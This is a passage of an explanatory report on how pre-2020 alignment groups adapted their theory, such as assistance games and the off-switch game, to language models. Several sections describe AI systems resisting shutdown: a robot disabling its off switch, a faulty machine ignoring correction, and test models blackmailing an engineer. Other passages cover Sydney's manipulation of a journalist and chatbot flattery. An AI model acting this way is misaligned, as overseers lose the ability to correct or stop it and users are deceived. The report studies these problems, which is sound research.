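# How alignment research groups founded before 2020 adapted to language models

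## The groups and their research before GPT-3

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want from them, including systems more capable than the people in charge. Research on it began well before chatbots brought it to public attention. Six groups in Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, founded between 2000 and 2018, worked on alignment or more broadly on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. In 2020 the San Francisco company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and their developers can train them further to answer questions, write code or act through other software. The groups had spent years preparing for powerful AI, but most of their theory was about a rather different kind of system.

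### The six groups around 2019

The oldest of the six groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley with no host university. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares led it by 2019. Its work was the most mathematical. MIRI's researchers wanted to know what good reasoning would mean for a real machine, which is part of the world it reasons about and can be altered by events in that world. They called this topic embedded agency, in contrast to textbook theory, which places an agent outside its environment. Since 2018, MIRI had kept most of its results private by default.

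The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, within the Faculty of Philosophy. He recruited from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics to study large questions about where civilisation is heading. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the staff at around 40 just before the pandemic, plus interns and visitors. Sandberg worked there and warns that his history is not unbiased. Besides AI, FHI studied biological risk, population ethics and the search for extraterrestrial life. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a team on AI governance, meaning how states and companies should manage the technology, and it became FHI's largest.

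The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, was formally established in early 2018. Its director, Greaves (2019), writes in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2019* that its main question is how someone should use a given amount of resources to do the most good. GPI works across philosophy and economics, though in 2019 all its researchers with doctorates were philosophers. They concentrated on longtermism, roughly the view that the best opportunities to do good lie in influencing the very far future. The institute was small. Greaves (2020), in *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020*, describes the arrival of four postdocs as nearly doubling the research team, which implies four or five people before that. None of the five working papers that Greaves summarised in 2019 is about AI, so GPI is an alignment group only through its association with FHI, with which it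 shared a university and a worry about extinction.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of two centres in Cambridge, in 2012. AI was one of four research areas in CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), alongside biological risks, extreme environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risks in general. Much of the AI work was bringing people together and giving advice. Staff helped run a safety workshop with over 20 papers at a major AI conference, and sent advice to UN, EU and US bodies. Shahar Avin ran more than a dozen exercises in which participants, some of them from leading AI companies, explored possible AI futures.

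The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in October 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The University of Cambridge presented it as a meeting place for philosophers, social scientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists ten projects, on topics including aligning AI with human values, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about AI. Most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. CFI asked how people can make the best of AI over the coming decades, the most open question among the six groups.

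The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) also began in 2016, at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. It was the group closest to mainstream computer science. In September 2020 it had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate students and postdocs and a staff of five, according to *Progress Report* by its faculty director (Russell, 2020). It was probably a little smaller in 2019, since the 2020 count came just after a record six new doctoral students joined. CHAI wanted to turn the whole of AI research towards provably safe systems, whose safe behaviour follows mathematically from stated assumptions.

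The six groups had overlapping staff and advisers. Russell sat on the advisory boards of CSER and MIRI. CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI. Andrew Critch developed a proof at MIRI about when two programs that can inspect each other will cooperate, and took it through peer review at CHAI. Jess Whittlestone worked for CSER and CFI at the same time. If two of the groups later moved in the same direction, the reason may simply be that they shared people.

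### The machine they expected

Most alignment researchers of the 2010s had an agent in mind: a program that observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and chooses its actions so as to score as highly as possible on a reward function. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

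where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. Everything then hangs on $R$. A strong maximiser will trade away whatever $R$ leaves out, if that buys it more of what $R$ contains. Russell calls AI with a fixed, known objective the "standard model". His everyday example is the social-media feed, whose operators set it to maximise engagement and which, in his view, has driven its users towards extremes.

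The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, summarised in a weekly newsletter that the CHAI student Rohin Shah had started, sets out the traditional argument for expecting powerful AI to look like this. If a system's preferences are inconsistent, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept but that leave it strictly worse off. A powerful system would not let this happen, so its preferences must be consistent. Theorems of decision theory then imply that it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. According to the argument, such a system pursues goals, and for most goals it helps to gain control over its own future, if necessary by taking that control from people.

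The theorems do not show that AI will be goal-directed. For any behaviour, one can write a utility function that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour, so a system can have a utility function in this sense without being goal-directed. The expectation of goal-directed AI rested on intuition and on conceptual arguments, which the review still describes as quite strong.

FHI supplied much of that conceptual case. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). It draws on two theses that he and his colleague Stuart Armstrong had developed in papers. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals give a system similar reasons for dangerous conduct, such as resisting shutdown. Armstrong, whom FHI hired in 2011,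 also looked for technical remedies. FHI counts *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, among its key papers. It addresses the problem that an agent that loses reward whenever its operators stop it may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong proposed making the agent learn as though the interruptions would not recur, and showed that some standard learning algorithms already have this property while others need a small change. The problem arises only if the agent maximises reward and keeps learning as it acts.

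Eric Drexler dissented within FHI too. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that companies would have little need for a single agent with goals of its own and would more likely build many specialised services. Sandberg, a colleague, thinks in hindsight that Drexler anticipated much of what came with language models. The case is mixed, because Drexler expected specialised services and a language model is one system that does many jobs.

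If nobody can write down the right $R$, a machine might still learn it by watching people, an approach researchers called value learning. This is difficult because behaviour depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and choose moves that achieve it, and the moves alone do not show which. To outperform its teachers, a machine therefore needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with given goals will act, and value learning seemed fragile whenever that model was wrong. CHAI proposed making the machine explicitly uncertain about human preferences and having it treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Its researchers formalised this as an assistance game between a person and a machine.

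### How a language model differs

Developers make a language model in a different order. Pretraining comes first. They take a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ so that it assigns high probability to each next word or word fragment given the ones before it. That is, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

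Nothing in this formula is a goal in the world. The result is a system that continues text, which is what GPT-3 did when OpenAI released it. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and raters mark which they prefer.
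3. The developers fit a second network, the reward model $r$, to those ratings. In the usual version, the probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for request $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. They train the language model to score well on $r$, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

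So the reward function, which was the starting point of the older theory, comes late and is applied to a system that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what people want and dislike. This weakens the old worry that a machine would have no idea what people value. The worry about $R$ remains, because step 4 is reward maximisation again, and $r$ measures what raters approve of on a limited set of examples, which can differ from what is true or good for them. A researcher who had spent the 2010s on misspecified rewards could reasonably think that language models presented a different problem, or that they presented the same problem in a new form.

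A reader commenting on the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* was surprised by how little attention the field had given to supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. The standard reply was that labelling everything people care about would be too expensive. The reader guessed that better learning from unlabelled data would let people label just enough to pick out "human values" from the concepts a system had already learned. This roughly describes pretraining followed by post-training.

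Russell did not mention language models in the plans he published in September 2020, about four months after GPT-3. He planned work on the theory of assistance games, embedded agency, cooperation among several AI systems, and rebuilding search, planning and reinforcement learning to allow for uncertain objectives. He touched on the issue indirectly when he described a "gaping hole" at the centre of AI research, the lack of a solid theory of why a system should know things, reason and plan when it could simply learn a rule that maps its history so far to its next action. A language model is such a rule, with the preceding text as its history. CHAI considered the question open and foundational, while companies were pressing ahead without an answer.

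### GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022

GPT-3 mattered more for alignment theory than ChatGPT did. From 2020, anyone in the field could see that large-scale text prediction produced a system with broad abilities and no evident goal, and could begin asking how that affected the older arguments. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, added less that was new in principle. It was a language model trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method in 2017 for video games and simulated robots.

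ChatGPT changed the audience for alignment research. Millions of people could now talk to a language model, and officials and journalists wanted to hear from groups they had been able to ignore. For example, Sandberg notes that openness in AI development became a hotly debated topic after ChatGPT, with some arguing that open research spreads the benefits and others that it spreads dangerous capabilities. Bostrom had already laid out the main considerations in a 2017 paper, and people now came looking for that analysis. For theoretical work, the main change was this new demand. That was much less true of experimental work, where better models gave researchers new things to test.

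### Pivot, recasting and holding course

A group pivots when it moves most of its new work to a different subject or a different kind of activity. FHI had already pivoted once. Around 2010 it was winding down its research on the ethics of human enhancement, and over the next few years it hired two technical AI safety researchers, held conferences on machine intelligence and made AI its main subject.

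Recasting is more conservative, in that a group keeps its framework and restates it so that it applies to language models. CHAI researchers had already done similar restating by 2020, when they had shown formally that many settings from other safety groups fit inside the assistance-game framework. A group that is holding course continues with its earlier questions and methods and uses language models at most as motivation. For example, a paper on how to weigh the welfare of future generations might open with a paragraph about ChatGPT that could be cut without affecting the rest.

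The easiest evidence to count is the share of a group's new papers that are about language models. If the group pivoted, that share should pass half. If it recast its earlier work, many papers will mention language models but take their definitions and theorems from the earlier framework. If it held course, the share will stay close to zero. The share also needs to be compared with that of machine learning as a whole, because much of the field turned to language models after 2022. If a computer-science group's share rose only as much as everyone else's, the rise is weak evidence about the group's own choices. MIRI's published papers are a poor sample because it kept most of its results internal.

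A group's hires are a more reliable sign of its priorities than its papers, because a post commits the group for years. A group shows which research it plans to pursue when it chooses between recruiting people to run experiments on language models and continuing to recruit decision theorists. But universities hire slowly, often on grants written before the technology existed, and FHI could not hire at all from 2020, so the absence of new hires there is not evidence either way.

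Statements of purpose are the weakest evidence, partly because groups write them for donors. They also differ in how much they rule out. CFI could start working on language models without changing its stated aim of making the best of AI. CHAI's commitment to provably beneficial systems is much more specific, so a change in that wording would suggest that its research had changed.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames years of friction with the faculty's administration, though the faculty might well disagree. The closure doesn't show whether FHI's ideas about AI were right. Survival isn't good evidence either, since an institute can stay open for years after its research has stopped producing anything. Some of FHI's work continued elsewhere, because its governance team had left the university in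 2021 and become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

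## Assistance games and what language models change in them

CHAI proposed a mathematical model, the assistance game, for how a machine should learn what people want. In this two-player game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Because the proposal is precise, one can examine how language models affected each of its assumptions.

### The definition

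*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from inverse reinforcement learning, an older form of value learning that assumes people act more or less optimally and infers the reward function that would explain their behavior. The paper identifies two flaws in using this method for alignment. First, a program that adopts the reward function it infers will end up with the wrong goal. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee, not want coffee itself. Second, and more subtly, people who know a machine is learning from them have good reason to act inefficiently. Someone who makes coffee as fast as possible teaches the machine less than someone who stops to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are.

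Their model, which they called CIRL after the paper's title, has these parts:

- a set $S$ of states of the world, and two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, where one value $\theta$ stands for what this particular person wants;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players receive;
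- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ that both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$.

At the start, chance draws the first state and $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. On every turn both see the state, both act, and each sees what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

where the human's policy may depend on $\theta$ and the robot's only on what it has observed. Apart from the second player, the change from the standard model is that $R$ now has an argument the machine cannot see. But the robot's score is the person's score, so the robot gains by finding out $\theta$ and the person gains by teaching it, without anyone writing "learn" or "teach" into the objective.

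An example from the paper shows how teaching a robot her preferences can serve a person better than acting for herself alone. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.52$, she slightly prefers paperclips, so acting for herself alone she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects people to act this way concludes that $\theta$ is above 0.5, guesses 0.75 (if all values were equally likely beforehand), and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that she hardly cares which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

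Games in which several players hold private information are usually too hard to solve exactly. This one is easier because the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state and keeps a probability distribution, called a belief, over the hidden part. The robot needs to remember nothing from the past except its belief about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) cut the remaining computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

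Anyone who wants to build an assistant usually simplifies further by fixing the human's policy $\pi^H$, that is, by committing to a human model. The person then becomes part of the robot's environment, a part whose behaviour depends on something hidden. After each human action the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule,

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta),$$

and it picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that belief, counting the value of what it will learn later. This is a POMDP again, with $(s,\theta)$ as the state and human behaviour as the evidence about $\theta$. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for this set-up in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In reward learning, a system first estimates a reward function and then maximises it. In assistance, learning and acting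 are one problem, so the assistant can do the part it is sure about, put off the rest, and ask a question when the answer would change what it does.

### The off switch

The most famous result about assistance games concerns an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when this incentive disappears. In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know $U$, the action's value to the person. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

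Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth -10, and the person knows which value is correct. If the person errs with probability $e$, by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one, the options compare as follows.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | -10 | 2 |
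| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to someone who errs with probability $e$ | $10(1-e)$ | $-10e$ | $6 - 10e$ |

Deferring to an error-free person is worth 4 more to the robot than acting, because the person will stop it in exactly the cases where it would have done harm. This advantage shrinks as the person becomes less reliable and disappears at $e = 0.4$.

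That threshold follows from a general rule. If the robot assigns probability $p$, at least a half, to the action being good, and the stakes are equal on both sides, deferring is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$. The robot should therefore defer as long as $e < 1-p$, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At $p = 0.95$, it should defer only if the person's error rate is below 5%.

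Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general versions. With a rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain about the person's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car that knows it should take a toddler to preschool. The toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody would want the car to let the child switch it off. They also modelled people who err mostly when little is at stake. In this model, the person allows the action with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, and a larger $\beta$ means a worse judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the problem with different game theory and keeps the warning that a robot too sure of what an irrational person wants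 has less reason to defer.

The robot must be unsure what people want, and it must also treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about what that person wants. If it treats being switched off as a random event, waiting for the person to decide can never be its single best choice.

### A chatbot that can ask

The same arithmetic applies to a much more ordinary case, a chatbot answering an ambiguous question. Suppose a user asks for the population of Georgia, and the chatbot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the US state and 0.3 to the country. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth -1, and asking which Georgia the user means subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and irritation. Answering at once has an expected value of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, while asking and then answering correctly yields 0.9. With these values, asking is better until the chatbot is 95% sure which Georgia the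 user means.

Now suppose developers train the chatbot with RLHF on single replies. Raters compare the clarifying question with a direct answer without seeing the next turn. Even if they score direct answers at their expected value of 0.4, they must score the question above 0.4 for the model to learn to ask it. A rater who finds questions unhelpful and gives this one 0.2 teaches the model to guess, even though the same person would be better off using a chatbot that asks.

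In the assistance game, asking a question is useful because the assistant can use the answer on its next turn. Single-turn training has no next turn, so it gives the model no reason to keep track of what it doesn't know about the user. *The Off-Switch Game* makes the underlying point that if an agent cannot learn anything more about its reward function, replacing its uncertainty with the average of the possible reward functions doesn't change its behavior. A reward model is an average of this kind, and in single-turn training nothing the language model writes can reveal more about what the user meant.

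Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, restated the assistance game for this setting. They work in Singapore and Oxford, so this is recasting by people outside Berkeley. The state is now the outside world plus the conversation so far, most of the actions are messages, and $\theta$ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language. The reward is the quality of the final result minus the user's costs of reading questions, writing replies and receiving wrong answers. They fix a user model, which turns the game into a POMDP, and since nobody can solve that POMDP exactly they approximate it one step ahead with a procedure named REVOIR:

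1. A language model proposes a handful of things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. For a candidate question, it simulates the replies that users with those intents would give, revises the scores after each reply, and estimates how good the best response would then be.
3. The assistant asks if that estimate, minus the costs, beats acting now.

They tested this on household tasks such as making an omelette, in a text simulation where the user has hidden preferences (non-dairy milk, for instance). With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR, so the number of questions did not explain REVOIR's better results.

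The calculation changes when the user can correct the assistant. Suppose a wrong answer to the Georgia question lowers the user's payoff by only $c$, because the user says "no, the country" and gets the right figure. Answering at once then yields $1 - 0.3c$, which beats asking whenever $c$ is below a third. It would be different if the chatbot were about to delete a folder, since a correction might not undo that. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a set of ambiguous questions to compare conversations that ended with the assistant's answer to conversations in which the user could correct it. REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, while all the other methods asked more.

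When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out intermediate steps before replying, it asked fewer questions, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. They suspect that it used the extra computation to compose a better answer. However, all the users in these experiments were simulated by language models. An assistant that looks only one step ahead can also miss questions that are useful only in combination.

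None of this is an argument against human feedback itself, since developers can also train a model on how well the conversation turns out after it asks a question. Several of the methods that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues review do this, usually with a fixed penalty per question and a conversation that ends at the first answer. Berkeley's experiments on models trained with human feedback, which this report covers later, found failures unrelated to ambiguous requests.

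### The assumptions, one at a time

Language models make it much easier to write down a prior over human goals. In the stationery example, $\Theta$ is a single number between 0 and 1, and before 2020 nobody had a plausible way to write down a $\Theta$ that covered what people might want from a general assistant. A language model can produce a reasonable list of possible goals for almost any request, but it is less good at weighting them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model grade each hypothesis in words instead of using the probabilities it assigns to each description, because typos and the length of the text often shift those probabilities. A hypothesis that the model never proposes gets no weight, which matters for people who want something unusual.

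*An accurate human model* has become easier to get but is still hard to check. The formulas of the 2010s treated people as optimisers with some random noise. A language model can simulate a customer who is vague, impatient or confused, in the words such a customer would use. When human annotators checked the simulated users in the ambiguous-question test, they agreed in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was acceptable. That may be good enough for a benchmark, but it means the likelihoods in the belief update above are wrong fairly often, in ways nobody has described. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in the Berkeley project *AssistanceZero*, name the human model and planning as the two obstacles to larger assistance games.

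Conversation also helps when a person's action suits more than one goal, an ambiguity that better modelling can't remove. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for machines that assume people act as if they were alone. Suppose someone fills a kettle, which is the best first step for both tea and coffee. However rational the machine takes the person to be, this one action can't make it certain that they want tea. If filling the kettle is the only best first step in both cases, the machine's belief doesn't change at all. A person who can talk to the machine can tell it which drink they want.

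*A machine that represents its uncertainty.* Language models have made this harder to achieve. A robot in an assistance game has an explicit belief $b(\theta)$ that its designers can inspect. A language model has probabilities for the next word. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, the probability that the next word is "Tbilisi" is not the probability that the user meant the country. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) tested three models that handle both images and text on a simple game in which a listener has to identify the object that a speaker describes. They told the models to ask for clarification when uncertain, but the models often failed to detect their uncertainty or turn it into a suitable question. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that the three models it covers did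 ask more questions when the beliefs that the researchers elicited from them were more spread out. Nearly all the questions named the specific piece that was easy to confuse, but the spread in beliefs was too weak a signal to trigger questions reliably.

These findings are about particular models, and newer ones may do better. A system can also avoid the problem by keeping the belief outside the network, as REVOIR does. Its language model supplies hypotheses and scores, and a short program with an explicit decision rule decides whether to ask. This makes the assumption about as easy to meet as it was in 2016, but it requires running the model many times per reply.

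Assistance games assume that a designer chooses the machine's objective. In Russell's programme, the only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and someone has to install it. In 2016 this looked like the easy part, since the designer of a planning program writes its objective down. Nobody writes down a language model's objective. Its dispositions come from a huge body of text and many thousands of ratings, and its developers find out afterwards what those dispositions are. REVOIR has a written objective, but a language model estimates every quantity in it. Language models have weakened this assumption more than the other three, and it is the one Russell talks about.

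### Russell's view: imitation humans

Russell objects that language models copy people. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes language-model training as imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce people's decisions about which words to write. But people choose words to get something, such as a vote, a sale or a marriage. Russell thinks a model will probably learn such goals as "modes" of writing, much as a multilingual model learns a mode for each language, and that a conversation can switch one on. His example is "Sydney", a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its search engine. In February 2023, while the journalist Kevin Roose tried to get it to talk about garden rakes, it spent pages telling him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

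In an April 2023 talk transcribed by the blog New Savanna (2023), Russell distinguished goals that anyone can pursue on anyone's behalf from what he calls indexical goals, which refer to the person who has them, such as wanting to drink coffee or rule the universe. A machine that learns that Russell likes coffee should bring him a cup, but a machine that imitates him will try to get coffee for itself. The 2016 paper raised the same coffee problem, but designers could easily fix it there by giving the robot the fixed objective of serving the human and letting it learn only the details. They can't apply that fix when the machine learns by imitation.

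Russell (2024) states the argument more strongly in *AI: What If We Succeed?*. He argues that goals drive the process that produces text and that, by Occam's razor, the simplest imitator will resemble that process, so "you're going to get goals inside the large language models". He calls them deviant goals, normal in a person but wrong in a machine, and considers the whole approach a fundamental mistake. More recently, in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he speaks of "imitation humans" and points to tests in which models that expected to be shut down blackmailed the engineer responsible.

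The weakest step in the argument is from representing goals to having them. To predict what a salesman will write next, a model has to represent that the salesman wants a sale, but it doesn't follow that the model wants one. Russell's account of modes fits this reading fairly well. He told the senators that a model's goals need not be consistent, so it might persuade one user that global warming is a threat and another that it is a hoax. Something that leads a model to argue opposite sides depending on the user is a strange kind of goal, though a system could still do plenty of damage while in the wrong mode. The blackmail tests show that the behaviour occurs, but they can't show that imitation causes it, because by Bostrom's older argument, a system with nearly any goal would resist shutdown, including a goal that arose in reinforcement learning.

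Russell also doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. In 2024 he said they may be a detour, and Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* quotes him in early 2026 as never having accepted that more scale would produce real intelligence. This forecast is separate from the imitation argument and makes it less important, because the goals language models pick up matter less if the models are a detour.

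His proposed solution has barely changed since 2016. In *TI pioneer*, he told ERR Novaator, the Estonian broadcaster's science desk, that chatbots flatter users because developers trained them to please, and that the solution is a machine that is never fully certain of its objective and serves humanity as a whole rather than one user. In October 2026, after OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, he said he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. His reason, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), was that people now think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want. He considers such a machine unattainable, and an assistance game does not require one.

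Russell doesn't claim that the alternative is ready. In the 2024 talk he mentions a solver that works out what a player of the video game Minecraft is building and helps, then lists what is missing: an account of how real people fall short of rationality, a theory for many people and many machines at once, and a way to stop machines from satisfying preferences by manipulating them. He has kept the assistance-game framework but rejected language models, whereas Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to implement it.

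### If the machine's model of people is wrong

The proofs about deference assume that the machine's prior is right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, shows that a machine may not defer if its prior is wrong. Let $\theta$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. A machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and -50 if $\theta$ is 1. With probability 0.1 a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine computes the risky action as worth $2 + 52\theta$. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it computes the value as 2 or 54, both more than 1. With probability 0.05 the machine has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50, which contributes -2.5 to the expected value of the game. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value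 is negative and the person does better not to switch the machine on.

An off switch does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. The machine is still uncertain about $\theta$, but carrying on is the best choice under every value it considers.

Carey then tries several patches. If programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, and the game is worth 0.9. This works until the machine finds a route on which nobody can press the button. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes machines that work correctly shut themselves down as well. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had proposed giving the machine a reward exactly equal to what it loses by shutting down. In Carey's version, that leaves the outcome to luck, because the machine will avoid the switch for even a trivial benefit. Carey himself recommends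 a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepts that badly specified uncertainty can leave a system resisting correction.

Language models may make the error less likely, because a prior made of English sentences covers far more of what people care about than the two possible values of one parameter that Carey's machine considers. But in REVOIR's question-answering test, the same language model proposes the user's possible intents, scores them, simulates the user, writes the answers and judges how good they are. If that model has a blind spot, it affects all five steps, and the assistant will be confidently wrong even if the code has no sign error.

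The better reply is to accept the objection and add the module. Carey thought that systems with such a module could probably be described within the CIRL framework. Russell seems to have reached a similar view, since in 2024 he wanted regulators to consider a non-removable detector for dangerous behaviour, backed by an off switch. Uncertainty about preferences would then give the machine a reason to cooperate in ordinary use, and people could still use the switch if the machine's model of them proved wrong.

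### If the machine has finished learning

MIRI's best-known objection, the problem of fully updated deference, applies even to a machine without bugs. In an assistance game, the machine defers because the person knows something it doesn't, and this reason weakens as the machine learns. Under the rule from the off-switch game, the machine defers while $e < 1-p$, so the human error rate it tolerates falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1. A machine that has learned everything it can about human preferences will act on its conclusions and treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explained this dispute between the two Berkeley groups to a wider audience.

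The robot may not even wait that long. Suppose the off-switch game has a fourth option, in which the robot disables the switch, studies the person until it knows whether the action is good, and then acts or refrains. The robot estimates that this option is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, while deferring is worth $6 - 10e$. If the person ever errs and studying is free, the robot therefore prefers to disable the switch now, before it knows whether the action is good.

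Defenders of assistance games answer that this is a problem only if the machine learns the wrong thing. If it has correctly worked out what people want, its refusal to stop does them no harm, and in the toddler's case everyone would choose that it refuse. The fourth option really is worth 6 if the machine's way of learning is sound. The objection then becomes the same as Carey's, that the outcome depends on whether the prior and the human model lead to the right answer once the machine has seen the evidence.

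MIRI's side can accept that and still think the objection holds. Researchers wanted machines that accept correction because they did not expect to get value learning right the first time. If deference lasts only when value learning succeeds, uncertainty about preferences does not protect against value learning failing. One could try to build a machine that believes it can never learn $\theta$ from watching people, but that machine would also have no reason to defer to their use of the switch.

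Researchers still disagree about how soon a machine would run out of things to learn. People's preferences change, partly because of the machines they use, and the original game can't represent this because it fixes $\theta$ at the start. A chatbot answering a stranger's one-line request is far from fully updated, and the evidence above suggests that it defers too little because it underestimates its uncertainty. MIRI's objection is much closer to being right for an assistant that has years of one person's messages in memory and high confidence in its own judgement.

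## Berkeley's studies of models trained on human feedback

Between late 2023 and late 2024, researchers at CHAI and their collaborators published a series of studies that applied the centre's older questions about learning rewards to RLHF. Russell calls the whole language-model approach a fundamental mistake, but in 2024 he co-wrote four of these papers, which bear on how companies train such models.

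The connection is fairly direct. RLHF is value learning in which the only human behaviour the machine learns from is people saying which of two things they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note that one can treat it as a special case of the assistance problem. Like all value learning, it needs a human model. The usual one is the formula that developers use to fit the reward model, with a term added for the rater's reliability. A rater prefers behaviour $s$ to behaviour $s'$ with probability

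$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s) - G(s'))\big),$$

where $G$ is the total reward of the behaviour and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable rater. If this is correct, unlimited comparisons reveal $G$ up to an additive constant, and that is enough to find the best policy.

But the formula describes people unrealistically, as a single rater who sees everything, never changes their mind about what matters, and makes only random mistakes. Most of the Berkeley studies remove one of these features and show what the trained model learns instead.

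### Raters who see only part of the work

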